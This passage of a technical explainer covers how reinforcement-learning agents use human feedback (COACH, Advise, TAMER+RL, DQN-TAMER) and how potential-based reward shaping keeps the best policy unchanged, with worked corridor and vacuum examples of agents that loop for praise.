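| Detour | 5.00 | 0 | −18.3 |
| Shortest route | 7.55 | −2.55 | −10.8 |

People praise the detour while it is an improvement and criticize it once the dog has learned a better route. Praise for the shortest route should also taper off as the dog improves, just as the advantage of the vacuum's kitchen turn drops to zero once the vacuum always makes that turn.

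If feedback equals the advantage, a dog that repeats its usual detour should get feedback near zero, but the middle row shows that people gave it the most negative average of the three. The difference between the alright and good groups was not statistically significant, so their order matters little, but both averages were clearly below zero. Perhaps people punish a lack of progress as well as a decline. The experiment gives good evidence that feedback depends on the agent's past behaviour, and weaker evidence that it equals the advantage. Experiment 2 of Ho and colleagues is consistent with this, since rewards fell as the dog improved but did not reach zero.

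### COACH

MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm on the advantage reading and called it COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. In an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, one component, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, estimates how much better or worse each result was than expected. That estimate is, on average, the advantage. If people's feedback already resembles an advantage, the agent needs no critic, and the trainer's number h can go straight into the policy update:

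θ ← θ + αh∇ log π(s, a)

The update moves the policy toward higher expected return if the trainer's feedback h equals the action value on average. It also works if the trainer subtracts any amount v(s) that is the same for every action in the state. The action probabilities add up to 1, so v(s) changes the update by v(s) × ∇Σπ(s, a) = v(s) × ∇1 = 0 on average. The trainer can therefore give the advantage, which is the action value minus V(s). The update is guaranteed to reach only a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves, and this assumes that the trainer judges the agent's current policy accurately from watching it.

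In the robot test, a trainer tried to teach five behaviours involving a pink ball and a cylinder to a TurtleBot, a small wheeled base with a camera. Three were simple, such as following the ball. The other two combined simpler behaviours. In one, the trainer first taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and then gave a +4 for the whole sequence. COACH learned all five behaviours, while TAMER learned only the three simple ones.

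TAMER's update rule also made the robot forget behavior it had learned. The trainer gave the robot many quick rewards for staying still in front of the ball, which added up to a large number, and then taught it to drive forward when it saw the cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once, it drove forward. TAMER had predicted a reward higher than +1 for staying still, so the single +1 lowered that prediction below the one for driving forward. In COACH, by contrast, a positive reward always makes the action more likely.

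This comparison somewhat favours COACH because the only trainer was a co-author who deliberately reduced praise as the robot improved. The results are also qualitative. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) adapted COACH to deep neural networks. It kept the update but restricted feedback to −1, 0 and +1, so trainers can set the direction of the change but can't convey how much better an action was.

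*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) criticizes the original COACH algorithm for ignoring the task's discount factor, γ. If trainers give plain rewards or right-or-wrong labels, COACH can settle on a policy that is best only when γ is close to 1. In the paper's example, going right earns 10 points at once, while going left earns 4 points and then 10 more. Left is better only if 4 + 10γ > 10, or γ > 0.6, but COACH behaves as if γ were 1. The paper's variant, E-COACH, multiplies the update at step t of an episode by γᵗ, and the paper proves that it converges for rewards, labels and advantages.

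The proof for labels seems to conflict with the dog experiments because the tasks end differently. The proof shows that an agent can learn the trainer's policy by adding up labels of 1 for right and 0 for wrong. It assumes that correct actions keep earning 1 forever, so every wrong step lowers the total. In the dog task, the correct last step ends all further praise. Shah and colleagues also ran the algorithms on a ten-by-ten grid, where E-COACH and ordinary Q-learning did well with all three kinds of feedback, while TAMER did badly with plain rewards and had difficulty with advantages. The feedback in these runs came from formulas rather than human trainers.

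### Advise and the label reading

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, treat each press as a noisy statement that an action is right or wrong. Their algorithm, Advise, assumes that every label is correct with probability C, independently of the others. Suppose an action has received r "right" labels and w "wrong" ones. If it really is right, the probability of those labels is proportional to Cʳ(1 − C)ʷ, and if it is wrong, to (1 − C)ʳCʷ. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

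P(right) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ), with Δ = r − w

If the vacuum's owner has approved of the kitchen turn three times and disapproved once, Δ is 2. If C is 0.8, the probability that the turn is right is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%. If C is 0.55, which makes the labels barely better than chance, the probability is only 60%.

Advise then multiplies these probabilities by the ones the agent has learned from the environment reward. Suppose the crumbs collected so far give the bedroom a probability of 70% and the kitchen 30%, and only one of the two turns can be right. The products are 0.3 × 0.94 for the kitchen and 0.7 × 0.06 for the bedroom, so after rescaling, the vacuum turns toward the kitchen 87% of the time. Praise doesn't enter the vacuum's estimates of future reward, so it can't earn anything by going in circles. A persistent trainer can still overrule the environment reward for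 a long time, because at C = 0.8, ten more approvals than disapprovals give odds of about a million to one.

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with a simulated trainer in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. They scored total reward during learning on a scale where 0 matches learning without feedback and 1 is the maximum. When the trainer labelled every action correctly in Pac-Man, Advise scored 0.77, compared with 0.54 for an agent that added the labels to its reward. When only 55% of labels were correct, Advise scored about zero and the additive agent scored −0.47, so feedback made the additive agent worse. The additive agent did slightly better than Advise when half the actions received feedback and 80% of it was correct. Advise also had the advantage of knowing C, the probability that a label is correct, while the researchers had tuned the other methods for perfect feedback.

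A designer rarely knows C. Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend Advise to several trainers and estimate each one's reliability as the labels come in. Their agent also requests feedback only on the actions for which its uncertainty is highest. It learned faster in most of their tasks, again with simulated trainers.

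### When the task has its own reward

Most of the evidence about what people mean comes from tasks with no environment reward. The dogs in Ho and colleagues' experiments earned points only from their trainers, and the researchers leave the interaction between the two kinds of reward to future work. MacGlashan and colleagues expected that COACH could easily incorporate environment rewards but did not test this. An environment reward could change the outcome of the dog task. For example, a large enough bonus for entering the house would make the loop less rewarding than going inside, and a small penalty for every step might do the same.

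In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015), 26 people labelled moves in recorded Pac-Man games as correct or bad. The Advise algorithm used these labels while an agent learned from the game's own score, with C, the assumed probability that a label is right, set to 0.7. On one board, the agent averaged 426 points over 1,000 games without a trainer, 444 with a simulated trainer and 462 with the human trainers. On a harder board, the averages were 354, 372 and 413, in the same order.

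The researchers had expected the simulated trainer to do better than people. It followed one winning strategy and marked every departure from it as bad, including moves from other winning strategies. People seem to have been more tolerant. The participants' labels helped an agent toward a goal that the score already defined correctly, and the agent would eventually have learned these boards without them. The participants also judged games the experimenters had played, so their feedback could not change as the agent improved. If they had watched it learn, they might have marked down moves they had approved earlier, and Advise would have treated the change as error.

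## Ways to combine human reward with environment reward

Advise, the label-based method, keeps praise out of the agent's reward. A more obvious approach is to add the trainer's number to the task's number:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + βH(s, a)

H is the raw numerical reward the trainer gives. An agent that learns from the environment reward R needs no change except replacing R with the combined reward R′, because a standard algorithm can learn from both in the same way.

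### The kitchen agent

MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen* describes a study in which 18 people used a slider from −1 to 1 to train Thomaz and Breazeal's robot in a virtual kitchen. The robot used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates action values from experience, and kept its estimates in a table. At each step it added the trainer's raw number to the task's reward, in effect setting β to 1, and tried to maximize the discounted total.

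Knox and Stone's version replaces the raw number H with the prediction Ĥ, so the sum includes a human term at every step, not only when someone moves a slider. The drawback is that a fixed Ĥ keeps rewarding an agent that collects praise without accomplishing anything, whereas a trainer who sees this happening can stop giving praise.

### A corridor where praise pays better than finishing

The problem appears even in a corridor with three places in a row: A, B and the goal G. The agent moves one place at a time. Entering G gives an environment reward of 1 and ends the episode, and all other moves give 0. The discount factor γ is 0.9. The trainer, or a model of the trainer, adds a reward of h for each step toward G and nothing for a step away from it.

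An agent at B can finish at once, which is worth 1 + h. It can also step back to A, return to B for another h, and repeat this forever:

0 + 0.9h + 0 + 0.9³h + … = 0.9h / (1 − 0.9²) = 0.9h / 0.19 ≈ 4.74h

When h is above about 0.27, 4.74h exceeds 1 + h, so looping is worth more than finishing. The agent then never enters G, although both the task and the trainer reward it for doing so.

Suppose the trainer also penalizes each backward step by the same amount h. The loop is then worth −h + 0.9h − 0.81h + … = −h/1.9, which is negative for any positive h.

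| Praise per step, h | Finishing at once | Looping, backward steps ignored | Looping, backward steps scolded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.20 | 0.95 | −0.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 2.37 | −0.26 |
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 4.74 | −0.53 |

Milder scolding can be enough. At h = 0.5, any punishment above about 0.17 per backward step makes finishing the better choice. But praise is easier to cancel in the corridor because every praised step in the loop has a matching backward step. The loop in Ho and colleagues' dog experiments had four praised steps and only two scolded ones, so scolding each step as strongly as the others were praised would not have cancelled the praise.

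A small β can also remove the loop. If each approval counts as 1 and β is 0.2, the first row of the table applies and the agent finishes. But the safe range of β depends on how far ahead the agent looks. With γ at 0.99, looping earns more reward than finishing once the weighted praise exceeds about 0.02 per step, so a weight that is harmless for a short-sighted agent can make a far-sighted one loop.

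### Four ways to use the same model

Adding Ĥ to the environment reward is only one way to combine the two. Knox and Stone compared four methods, all for agents that learn action values Q. They call only the first "reward shaping".

| Method | Formula | What Ĥ changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + βĤ(s, a) | The learned values, and through them the choice of action |
| Q augmentation | Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + βĤ(s, a), whenever the agent uses Q | Both the learning update and the choice of action |
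| Action biasing | Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + βĤ(s, a), only when the agent chooses an action | The choice of action |
| Control sharing | With probability min(β, 1), take the action with the highest Ĥ; otherwise choose as usual | The choice of action |

Action biasing adds βĤ to each action's learned value, while control sharing chooses the action with the highest Ĥ with probability β, regardless of learned value. Suppose the robot vacuum has learned from crumbs that turning toward the bedroom is worth 5 and turning toward the kitchen is worth 4, while Ĥ is −0.5 for the bedroom and +1 for the kitchen. Under action biasing with β at 0.5, the totals are 4.75 and 4.5, so the vacuum still goes to the bedroom. With β at 1, they are 4.5 and 5, so it goes to the kitchen. Under control sharing with β at 0.5, Ĥ sends the vacuum to the kitchen half the time, and would do so even if the bedroom were worth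 500.

As with Advise, neither method can produce the loop in the corridor, because praise stays out of the learned values. An agent that has learned the environment's values correctly rates finishing from B at 1 and stepping back at 0.81, the value of reaching G two steps later. Praise of 0.5 for finishing widens the gap. The trainer can still cause harm by influencing the choice of action. If the trainer disapproves of finishing by 0.5 and β is 1, the total for finishing falls to 0.5, and the agent turns back despite its correct learned values until the trainer's influence fades enough.

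Q augmentation is harder to see through. SARSA, the algorithm in these experiments, normally corrects its estimates by an error that compares what it expected with what it got:

δ = R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

With Q augmentation, the agent replaces Q with Q + βĤ in both positions, so learning settles when the sum, rather than Q alone, matches the return from the environment. In the corridor, with β at 1 and praise of 0.5, the learned Q for finishing at B settles at 0.5, which brings the total to 1. Praise makes the agent favor the action at first, and experience then cancels this effect. The cancellation is exact only when the agent keeps a separate value for each state and action. Knox and Stone point out that the method is then equivalent to "look-ahead advice", an existing form of reward shaping. Of the four methods, they kept β constant only for this one and reduced it after every episode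 for the others.

### Mountain car and cart pole

*Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) was the first comparison of ways to combine the two rewards. A person first trained a TAMER agent, and a second agent then learned from the environment reward with help from the first agent's fixed Ĥ. Knox and Stone later named this arrangement "sequential TAMER+RL". It was meant to combine the fast start of TAMER agents with the better long-run performance of ordinary reinforcement learning.

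The task was mountain car, in which a car in a valley between two hills has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to reach the top of one. The agent loses 1 point per step until the car arrives. The researchers took two models from 19 people who had trained agents on this task, the best one and one that performed near the middle. They tested eight ways of using each model over runs of 500 episodes. For each method that needed a weight, they tried four to six and reported the best one.

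Action biasing earned the most reward over the whole run with both models, and control sharing came second. Only these two methods beat the best trainer's TAMER agent on that measure. Several methods also produced better driving at the end of the run than SARSA alone, and most of these stayed ahead even when SARSA had twice as many episodes.

Four of the eight methods were not in the later comparison. Three changed the learner before it started, by giving it Ĥ as an extra input, setting its first value estimates to match Ĥ, or adding "do what the TAMER agent would do" to its list of actions. All three were among the four worst methods. Knox and Stone suspect this is because they had tuned SARSA's settings for the unmodified learner. The fourth converted Ĥ into a potential function and had the least effect of any method.

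The results also depended on SARSA's initial value estimates. If every action starts at 0 in a task where a good run earns a total reward of about −100, estimates can only fall as the agent gathers experience. An agent that follows the trainer's advice tries the good actions first, so their estimates fall first, and the untried bad actions look better by comparison. Starting the estimates at about −120 avoids this because good actions then turn out better than expected. Nearly every combination did better with the lower starting values, although SARSA alone did better with the higher ones. With the higher values, plain reward shaping was the only method that consistently improved final performance.

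In their 2012 study, Knox and Stone repeated the mountain car experiment with the four methods in the table and added cart pole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on it and earns 1 point for each step the pole stays up. One of the researchers trained the model for this task. A method had to meet four criteria to count as fully successful: it had to beat both SARSA alone and the TAMER agent alone, over the whole run and also at its end.

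| Method | Mountain car | Cart pole |
|---|---|---|
| Action biasing | Met all four criteria | Met all four criteria |
| Control sharing | Met all four criteria | Met all four criteria |
| Q augmentation | Beat SARSA on both measures, and the TAMER agent at the end of the run | Met all four, but did significantly worse than action biasing and control sharing |
| Reward shaping | Beat SARSA on both measures, and the TAMER agent at the end of the run | No significant change from SARSA on either measure |

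These results use the best weight for each method, which a designer facing a new task would not know. So the researchers also compared how each method did at its worst weight, how wide a range of weights helped, and whether any single weight worked on both tasks. The methods ranked in the same order, with action biasing and control sharing ahead, then Q augmentation, then reward shaping.

Knox and Stone argue that a method does better the more directly it affects the choice of action, and worse the more it affects the update of the learned values. Designers add a shaping reward to make an agent explore promising actions, but the reward does this indirectly, by first distorting the values the agent learns. Action biasing and control sharing guide exploration directly and let the agent learn accurate values from experience. Q augmentation affects both action choice and value updates, and its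 performance fell between that of reward shaping and the other two methods.

### How much weight two small tasks can bear

The explanation is plausible, and Q augmentation's middle position in the ranking supports it. But the whole ranking is based on three trained models, one learning algorithm and two tasks that a computer can simulate in moments. The 2012 mountain car experiments also reused the 2010 training records, so they confirm the calculations more than they add a new test. Knox and Stone mention one independent result, Sridharan's finding that action biasing improved learning in keepaway, a simulated soccer exercise. That supports action biasing but doesn't show how it compares with the other methods.

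Loops probably don't explain the cart pole result either. The goal of that task is to keep going as long as possible, so an agent that keeps going to collect praise is also doing what the task requires. The cause may instead be that praise for keeping the pole up mostly duplicates the point the agent already gets for each such step. If so, reward shaping would be weak for different reasons in different tasks, and the size of its effect would be hard to predict in a new task.

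A more basic limit is that the researchers scored every agent by environment reward, which favours methods that leave the environment's values unchanged. Leaving them unchanged can be a defect if the trainer's reward is meant to correct the environment reward.

Suppose the owner disapproves only when the vacuum is about to go through the nursery door. An agent that learns from R′ can propagate that disapproval to earlier choices, so the turn that leads to the door also loses value and the vacuum goes elsewhere. Under action biasing with Q-learning, the value of that turn still includes the reward for the nursery's crumbs, so the vacuum may repeatedly approach the door and turn away. SARSA reduces this problem because it learns from the actions the agent actually takes, including turning away. But under action biasing with either algorithm, the vacuum enters the nursery once β has faded.

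Some designers let human feedback influence the agent's choice of action without fading over time. In their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues describe Human Intervention RL, in which a person watches the agent train and blocks catastrophic actions. A classifier learns from the blocked actions and takes over the blocking. The survey treats a block as very strong disapproval, which makes the method similar to TAMER+RL without positive feedback. A block can stop an action even when the environment reward favours it, so it can correct a bad reward, but only by forbidding particular actions.

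### DQN-TAMER

Knox and Stone's agents used simple value functions built from features their designers had chosen. Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, carried the idea over to neural networks. One network learns Q from the environment reward with the deep Q-network algorithm (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network in place of a table. A second network learns Ĥ in the manner of Deep TAMER. The networks train separately and meet only when the agent picks an action:

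a = argmax [α_q Q(s, a) + α_h Ĥ(s, a)]

Both weights start at 1, and α_h shrinks by 0.01% at each step, so it halves about every 7,000 steps. The agent is an ordinary DQN when α_h is zero and Deep TAMER when α_q is zero. The survey *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) notes that the rule is action biasing with deep networks.

Arakawa and colleagues tested DQN-TAMER in an eight-by-eight maze and in Taxi, a five-by-five grid where the agent must pick up a passenger and drop them at the right place. A program simulated the human trainer. It sent +1 when the agent moved closer to its target and −1 otherwise, skipped some steps at random, and in some tests stopped giving feedback after 30 episodes. Feedback could also arrive late, with 60% of signals coming one step after the action and 10% two steps after. The researchers averaged results over 30 runs for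 each of four agents: DQN, DQN with the feedback added to its reward, Deep TAMER, and DQN-TAMER.

DQN-TAMER learned fastest and performed best. When feedback stopped, Deep TAMER stopped improving, while DQN-TAMER kept learning from the environment. The agent that added feedback to its reward beat plain DQN only when the feedback arrived on time.

This result may not confirm the ranking, because the comparison changes two things at once. DQN-TAMER spreads each signal over the last few actions before learning from it. The shaping agent appears to have had no such correction, so 70% of the signals would have reached it after it had moved on to a later step. In Knox and Stone's experiments, all four methods used the same Ĥ, and the delay had been dealt with before the experiments began. DQN-TAMER's advantage under delay may therefore come mostly from its model of the trainer rather than from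 where that model enters the agent's decisions.

The simulated trainer's feedback also suits the summed reward better than people's feedback does. It penalizes a step away from the target as much as it rewards a step toward it, which removes the loop in the corridor. The 2021 survey warns that real feedback leans toward praise, so feedback calculated from distance may not give representative results. The survey also calls the gains over the baselines slight. Arakawa and colleagues also trained a small robot car in a physical maze using a person's facial expressions as feedback, and the car learned even though the software misread about 15% of them. This was a demonstration, and they did not compare the method with others.

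### Whether the ranking has held

This has partly held up. *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) is the most direct test. It tested all four methods with Q-learning on a small Pac-Man board and on cart pole. Ten volunteers each trained agents five times on a task, giving input on about 1% of steps. A single run took an hour or more.

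When people trained agents in Pac-Man, action biasing and control sharing did better than reward shaping and Q augmentation, as Knox and Stone would have predicted. In cart pole, the four methods performed about equally, and all were only slightly better than Q-learning without a trainer. Yu and colleagues think the pole's continuous motion strained the trainers' attention and led to more mistakes.

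The researchers used simulated trainers so they could control the mistakes in the feedback. In cart pole, when the trainer gave feedback on every step but was right only half the time, control sharing never settled on a good policy, and the other three methods did far worse than Q-learning alone. When the trainer was right 51% of the time, reward shaping did slightly better than Q-learning. More generally, action biasing and control sharing did much worse than reward shaping and Q augmentation when feedback was full of errors. The researchers also tested a trainer that made few errors but whose signals were ten times larger. Each error then put a huge number into the agent's reward, and reward shaping and Q augmentation suffered most.

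So the ranking reverses under bad feedback, at least in simulation. Yu and colleagues suggest that this happens because methods that act on the agent's choices pass the trainer's errors straight into behaviour. Their set-up probably made this worse. The trainer named the best action, and the agent immediately assigned +10 to that action and −10 to every other. Knox and Stone's agents used Ĥ, which averages over many judgments, so a single mistake would have had much less effect. The reversal is a good reason to distrust action biasing with raw, unreliable feedback, but a weaker reason to distrust it with a well-trained model.

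Yu and colleagues also built an agent that picks one of the four methods before each episode, favouring those that have earned more environment reward. In Pac-Man with human trainers, it outperformed each method used alone. It chose action biasing most often during learning, but by the end it used all four about equally. This selection rule makes sense only when human reward is meant to guide the agent towards more environment reward, since it would drop any method whose corrections reduce that reward.

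Reward shaping can have a larger effect than it did in cart pole. Mathewson and Pilarski (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning based Embodied Agents Modelling Human Users Through Interaction*, simulated a robot whose right arm had to copy the movements of its left, and added simulated human feedback directly to the environment reward. Without feedback, the arm was off by 0.22 radians on average. The error fell to 0.12 with the best feedback settings and rose to 0.38 with the worst. The best result comes from only seven runs and the worst from four, and both were picked from a large set of combinations. Oddly, the trainer was right 60% of the time in the best case and 90% in the worst, so chance may account for much of the spread. Still, the experiment suggests that simply adding human feedback to the environment reward can either help or hurt performance.

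There is little recent evidence because researchers have tended to pick one method without comparing it with the others. The closest to a new test is the 2026 experiment by Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, in which brain recordings helped when used to adjust the action values but not when used to adjust the reward. This agrees with the older ranking, although the recordings were not deliberate judgments by a trainer. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025) sorts methods by whether they apply advice to the reward, the values, the decision or the policy, and uses human advice to bias exploration.

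GUIDE, the system with the hovering mouse, went back to adding the human reward to the environment reward. Zhang and colleagues chose this because treating human feedback as a value makes it hard to include the environment's reward, whereas two rewards can simply be added and any off-the-shelf algorithm can learn from the sum. Ji and Chen used the same sum while the trainer was present and changed only what the agent learns from afterwards. The sum is also more convenient than action biasing, which has to compare Q + βĤ across every available action. That comparison is easy for a car with three throttle settings but awkward for a robot that can turn its joints by any angle. GUIDE's gains over the same algorithm without a trainer show that the sum can work with real people in larger tasks than mountain car, but Zhang and colleagues did not test whether action biasing would have worked better.

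## When an added reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. To help the agent find the goal, they added a reward for riding toward it, but no penalty for riding away. The agent learned to ride around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. On each lap, it collected the extra reward while riding toward the goal and lost nothing while riding away.

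The task already specified where the bicycle should go, so the added reward was meant as guidance. A year later, *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) described a form of added reward that cannot cause this failure.

### Potential differences

The added reward is the discounted change in the potential Φ, the designer's score for each state:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

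Ng and colleagues proved that a policy is best under R + F if and only if it is best under R. The course notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with a similar result from 1975.

Lecture slides by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, include a small version of the bicycle problem. Four positions in a row lead to a goal worth 100 points, each step that doesn't reach the goal costs 1, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds 3 points for each step forward, a step forward earns 2 and a step back costs 1. The rider can therefore gain a point by going forward and back, and can repeat this forever. If the designer instead gives the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a step forward still earns 2, but a step back costs 4. The round trip then loses 2 points, as it did without the added reward.

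The proof is a sum in which almost everything cancels. Over T steps, the added rewards come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each state's potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so all but the first and last cancel, leaving γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares this to potential energy in physics, where the energy needed to climb a hill depends only on where the path starts and ends. When the agent goes on forever, with γ below 1 and Φ bounded, the first term shrinks to zero and the total is −Φ(s₀). The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and their order stays the same.

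The same argument works from any state, so the action values under the two rewards are related by Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s). The difference is the same for every action in a state. As Klassen notes, this holds for every policy, so a policy that is nearly best under one reward is nearly best under the other.

In the corridor with places A and B and goal G, let Φ(B) = 0.5 and Φ(A) = Φ(G) = 0. With γ = 0.9, moving from B to either A or G adds −0.5 to the reward, and moving from A to B adds 0.45.

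| Behaviour from B | Return under R | Return under R + F |
|---|---|---|
| Finish at once | 1 | 0.5 |
| Step back once, return and finish | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| Loop forever | 0 | −0.5 |

Every return falls by Φ(B), so finishing at once remains best.

Φ cannot change which policy is best, but it can change how quickly the agent finds that policy. Klassen points out that if Φ(s) were the best return available from each state, the best return under R + F would be zero everywhere, which would make learning easy. Designers therefore try to approximate that return. For a grid where moves succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise went in a random direction, Ng and colleagues made a rough estimate of the steps remaining by dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8, and used minus that estimate as Φ.

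### Why the final state needs a potential of zero

When an episode ends, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) does not vanish, and the agent can influence it by choosing where or when to finish. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The first earns no environment reward but has a potential of 1,000, and the second earns 100 and has a potential of 10. From a state with potential 0, entering the first gives a total reward of 1,000γ, and entering the second gives 100 + 10γ. The agent therefore prefers the first state whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, even though it earns no environment reward there.

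Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops. The two choices are then worth 0 and 100, as they should be. He had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on the last step, but the same misleading difference can then occur one step before the end.

The rule also covers episodes that stop at a time limit. If a designer stops each episode after 1,000 steps, the state the agent is in at that point needs a potential of zero for that episode, though it can keep its usual potential in others. This is easy to overlook because a potential based on distance, for example, is nonzero in nearly every state.

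### Whether other added rewards can be safe

Ng and colleagues also showed that any other form of added reward may lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

The corridor shows why the qualification matters. Suppose a trainer gives h for each step toward G, and we want this praise to be a potential difference with Φ(G) = 0. The step from B to G requires −Φ(B) = h, so Φ(B) is −h. The step from A to B requires 0.9Φ(B) − Φ(A) = h, so Φ(A) is −1.9h. This fixes the reward for stepping back from B to A:

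0.9Φ(A) − Φ(B) = −1.71h + h = −0.71h

So the trainer would have to punish every backward step by exactly 0.71h, which is about 0.36 when h is 0.5. But in this corridor, any punishment above about 0.17 makes finishing the best choice. Many rewards that are not potential differences would therefore work here, but a person has to know the environment to tell which of them are safe.

Partial knowledge of the environment may not help much. Jenner and colleagues consider a designer who knows that certain moves are impossible, such as passing through a wall, but not how likely the remaining moves are. Potential differences are still the only added rewards guaranteed to be safe, provided that whenever a state can lead to two different next states, separate actions could lead to them.

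Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* that, in any nontrivial environment, some added rewards preserve the best policies without being potential differences of the usual kind. This is compatible with Jenner and colleagues' result because Forbes and colleagues consider one environment at a time, while Jenner and colleagues require a single added reward to preserve the best policies across a range of environments.

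### Why people's approval rarely has this form

Without discounting, a potential difference adds up to zero around any loop. People's feedback doesn't have to, as Ho and colleagues' dog experiments showed.

A potential difference also depends only on the states before and after a step, so two actions that lead from the same state to the same next state earn the same F, even if the trainer likes one and dislikes the other. A fixed Φ gives a step the same reward throughout training, whereas people's feedback often depends on the agent's earlier behaviour.

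A designer can still fit human feedback into this form. In their first comparison, Knox and Stone used the highest predicted human reward in each state as that state's potential. But this discards the trainer's feedback on individual actions, which may help explain why this method had the least effect of their eight.

### Potentials that depend on the action

Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended the potential to pairs of states and actions:

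F(s, a, s′, a′) = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

Here a′ is the action the agent takes next. The sum cancels as before, but what remains now depends on the action: Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a). Different actions in the same state can lose different amounts, so the action with the highest Q′ may not be the best one. The agent has to add the potential back when it chooses:

a = argmax [Q′(s, a) + Φ(s, a)]

Suppose a trainer wants to encourage finishing at B and sets Φ(B, finish) to 0.5, with every other potential at 0. Under R, finishing is worth 1, and stepping back once before finishing is worth 0.81. With the potential-based reward added, the value of finishing drops to 0.5 while the value of stepping back stays at 0.81, so an agent that picks the higher value steps back, contrary to the trainer's aim. Adding the potential back to each action's value restores the original 1 and 0.81. This method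 is called "look-ahead advice", and Knox and Stone's Q augmentation is equivalent to it.

A trainer could avoid the problem by also giving suitable potentials to the agent's possible next actions, but Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, observe that this requires knowledge of the environment. A trainer would also rather just praise an action than set potentials for the ones that could follow.

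### Turning arbitrary advice into a potential

Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to let people do that. Their method, dynamic potential-based advice, takes any reward H and learns a potential whose differences reproduce it. While the agent learns its action values, it also learns Φ as a second set of values, using the negative of the advice as the reward:

Φ(s, a) ← Φ(s, a) + η[−H(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)]

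The step size is η. Once learning settles, the part in brackets is zero on average, so the potential difference γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals the advice H(s, a) on average.

Because Φ changes during learning, the method needs a version of the theorem for changing potentials. Devlin and Kudenko proved one in 2012 for potentials that depend only on the state. Harutyunyan and colleagues extended it to potentials that also depend on the action, and calculated that the added rewards sum to −Φ₀(s, a), where Φ₀ is the potential at the start of learning. If Φ₀ is zero everywhere, the agent can choose the action with the highest learned value without adding Φ₀ back.

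Their experiments seemed to support this. In a 20 × 20 grid with the goal in the opposite corner from the start, the advice gave +1 for every move right or down. An agent that added this advice directly to its reward got worse over 100 episodes because it learned to move in a loop instead of heading for the goal. An agent that received the same advice through the learned potential learned faster than one without advice.

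They also tested the method on cart pole, with a small reward for pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. The numbers below show how many steps an agent kept the pole up, out of a possible 10,000, averaged over 50 runs.

| Use of the advice | Best γ for each method | γ = 0.8 for all |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,122 | 3,122 |
| Added directly to the reward | 6,821 | 3,405 |
| Used as the potential itself | 3,963 | 66 |
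| Turned into a learned potential | 9,181 | 5,228 |

The third row shows how badly an agent can perform if a designer treats praise for an action as if it were already a potential.

### The flaw in the proof

Five years later, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, showed that the method does not preserve the best policy. The error lies in where the sum starts. Harutyunyan and colleagues added up the rewards from the first step of learning, but the agent has to choose actions at every later step too. For an agent that takes action a in state s at step t, the added rewards from then on are

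[γΦₜ₊₁(s′, a′) − Φₜ(s, a)] + γ[γΦₜ₊₂(s″, a″) − Φₜ₊₁(s′, a′)] + … = −Φₜ(s, a)

The current potential, Φₜ, remains, so Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φₜ(s, a). Starting Φ at zero helps only with the agent's first choice. For every later choice, the agent has to add Φₜ back. Devlin and Kudenko's version avoids this problem because a potential that depends only on the state shifts all the actions in that state equally, however much it changes over time.

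The formula also shows that an uncorrected agent maximizes the total return from R and H together, as if the designer had simply added the advice to the reward. Φ accumulates the negative of the advice, so −Φₜ(s, a) estimates all the advice reward still to come, and adding it to Q(s, a) gives that total. In the corridor, with praise of 0.5 per forward step, a fully learned potential would again make looping worth more than finishing. It is less clear why the method avoided the loop in the 20 × 20 grid, but 100 episodes may have been too few for the potential to settle.

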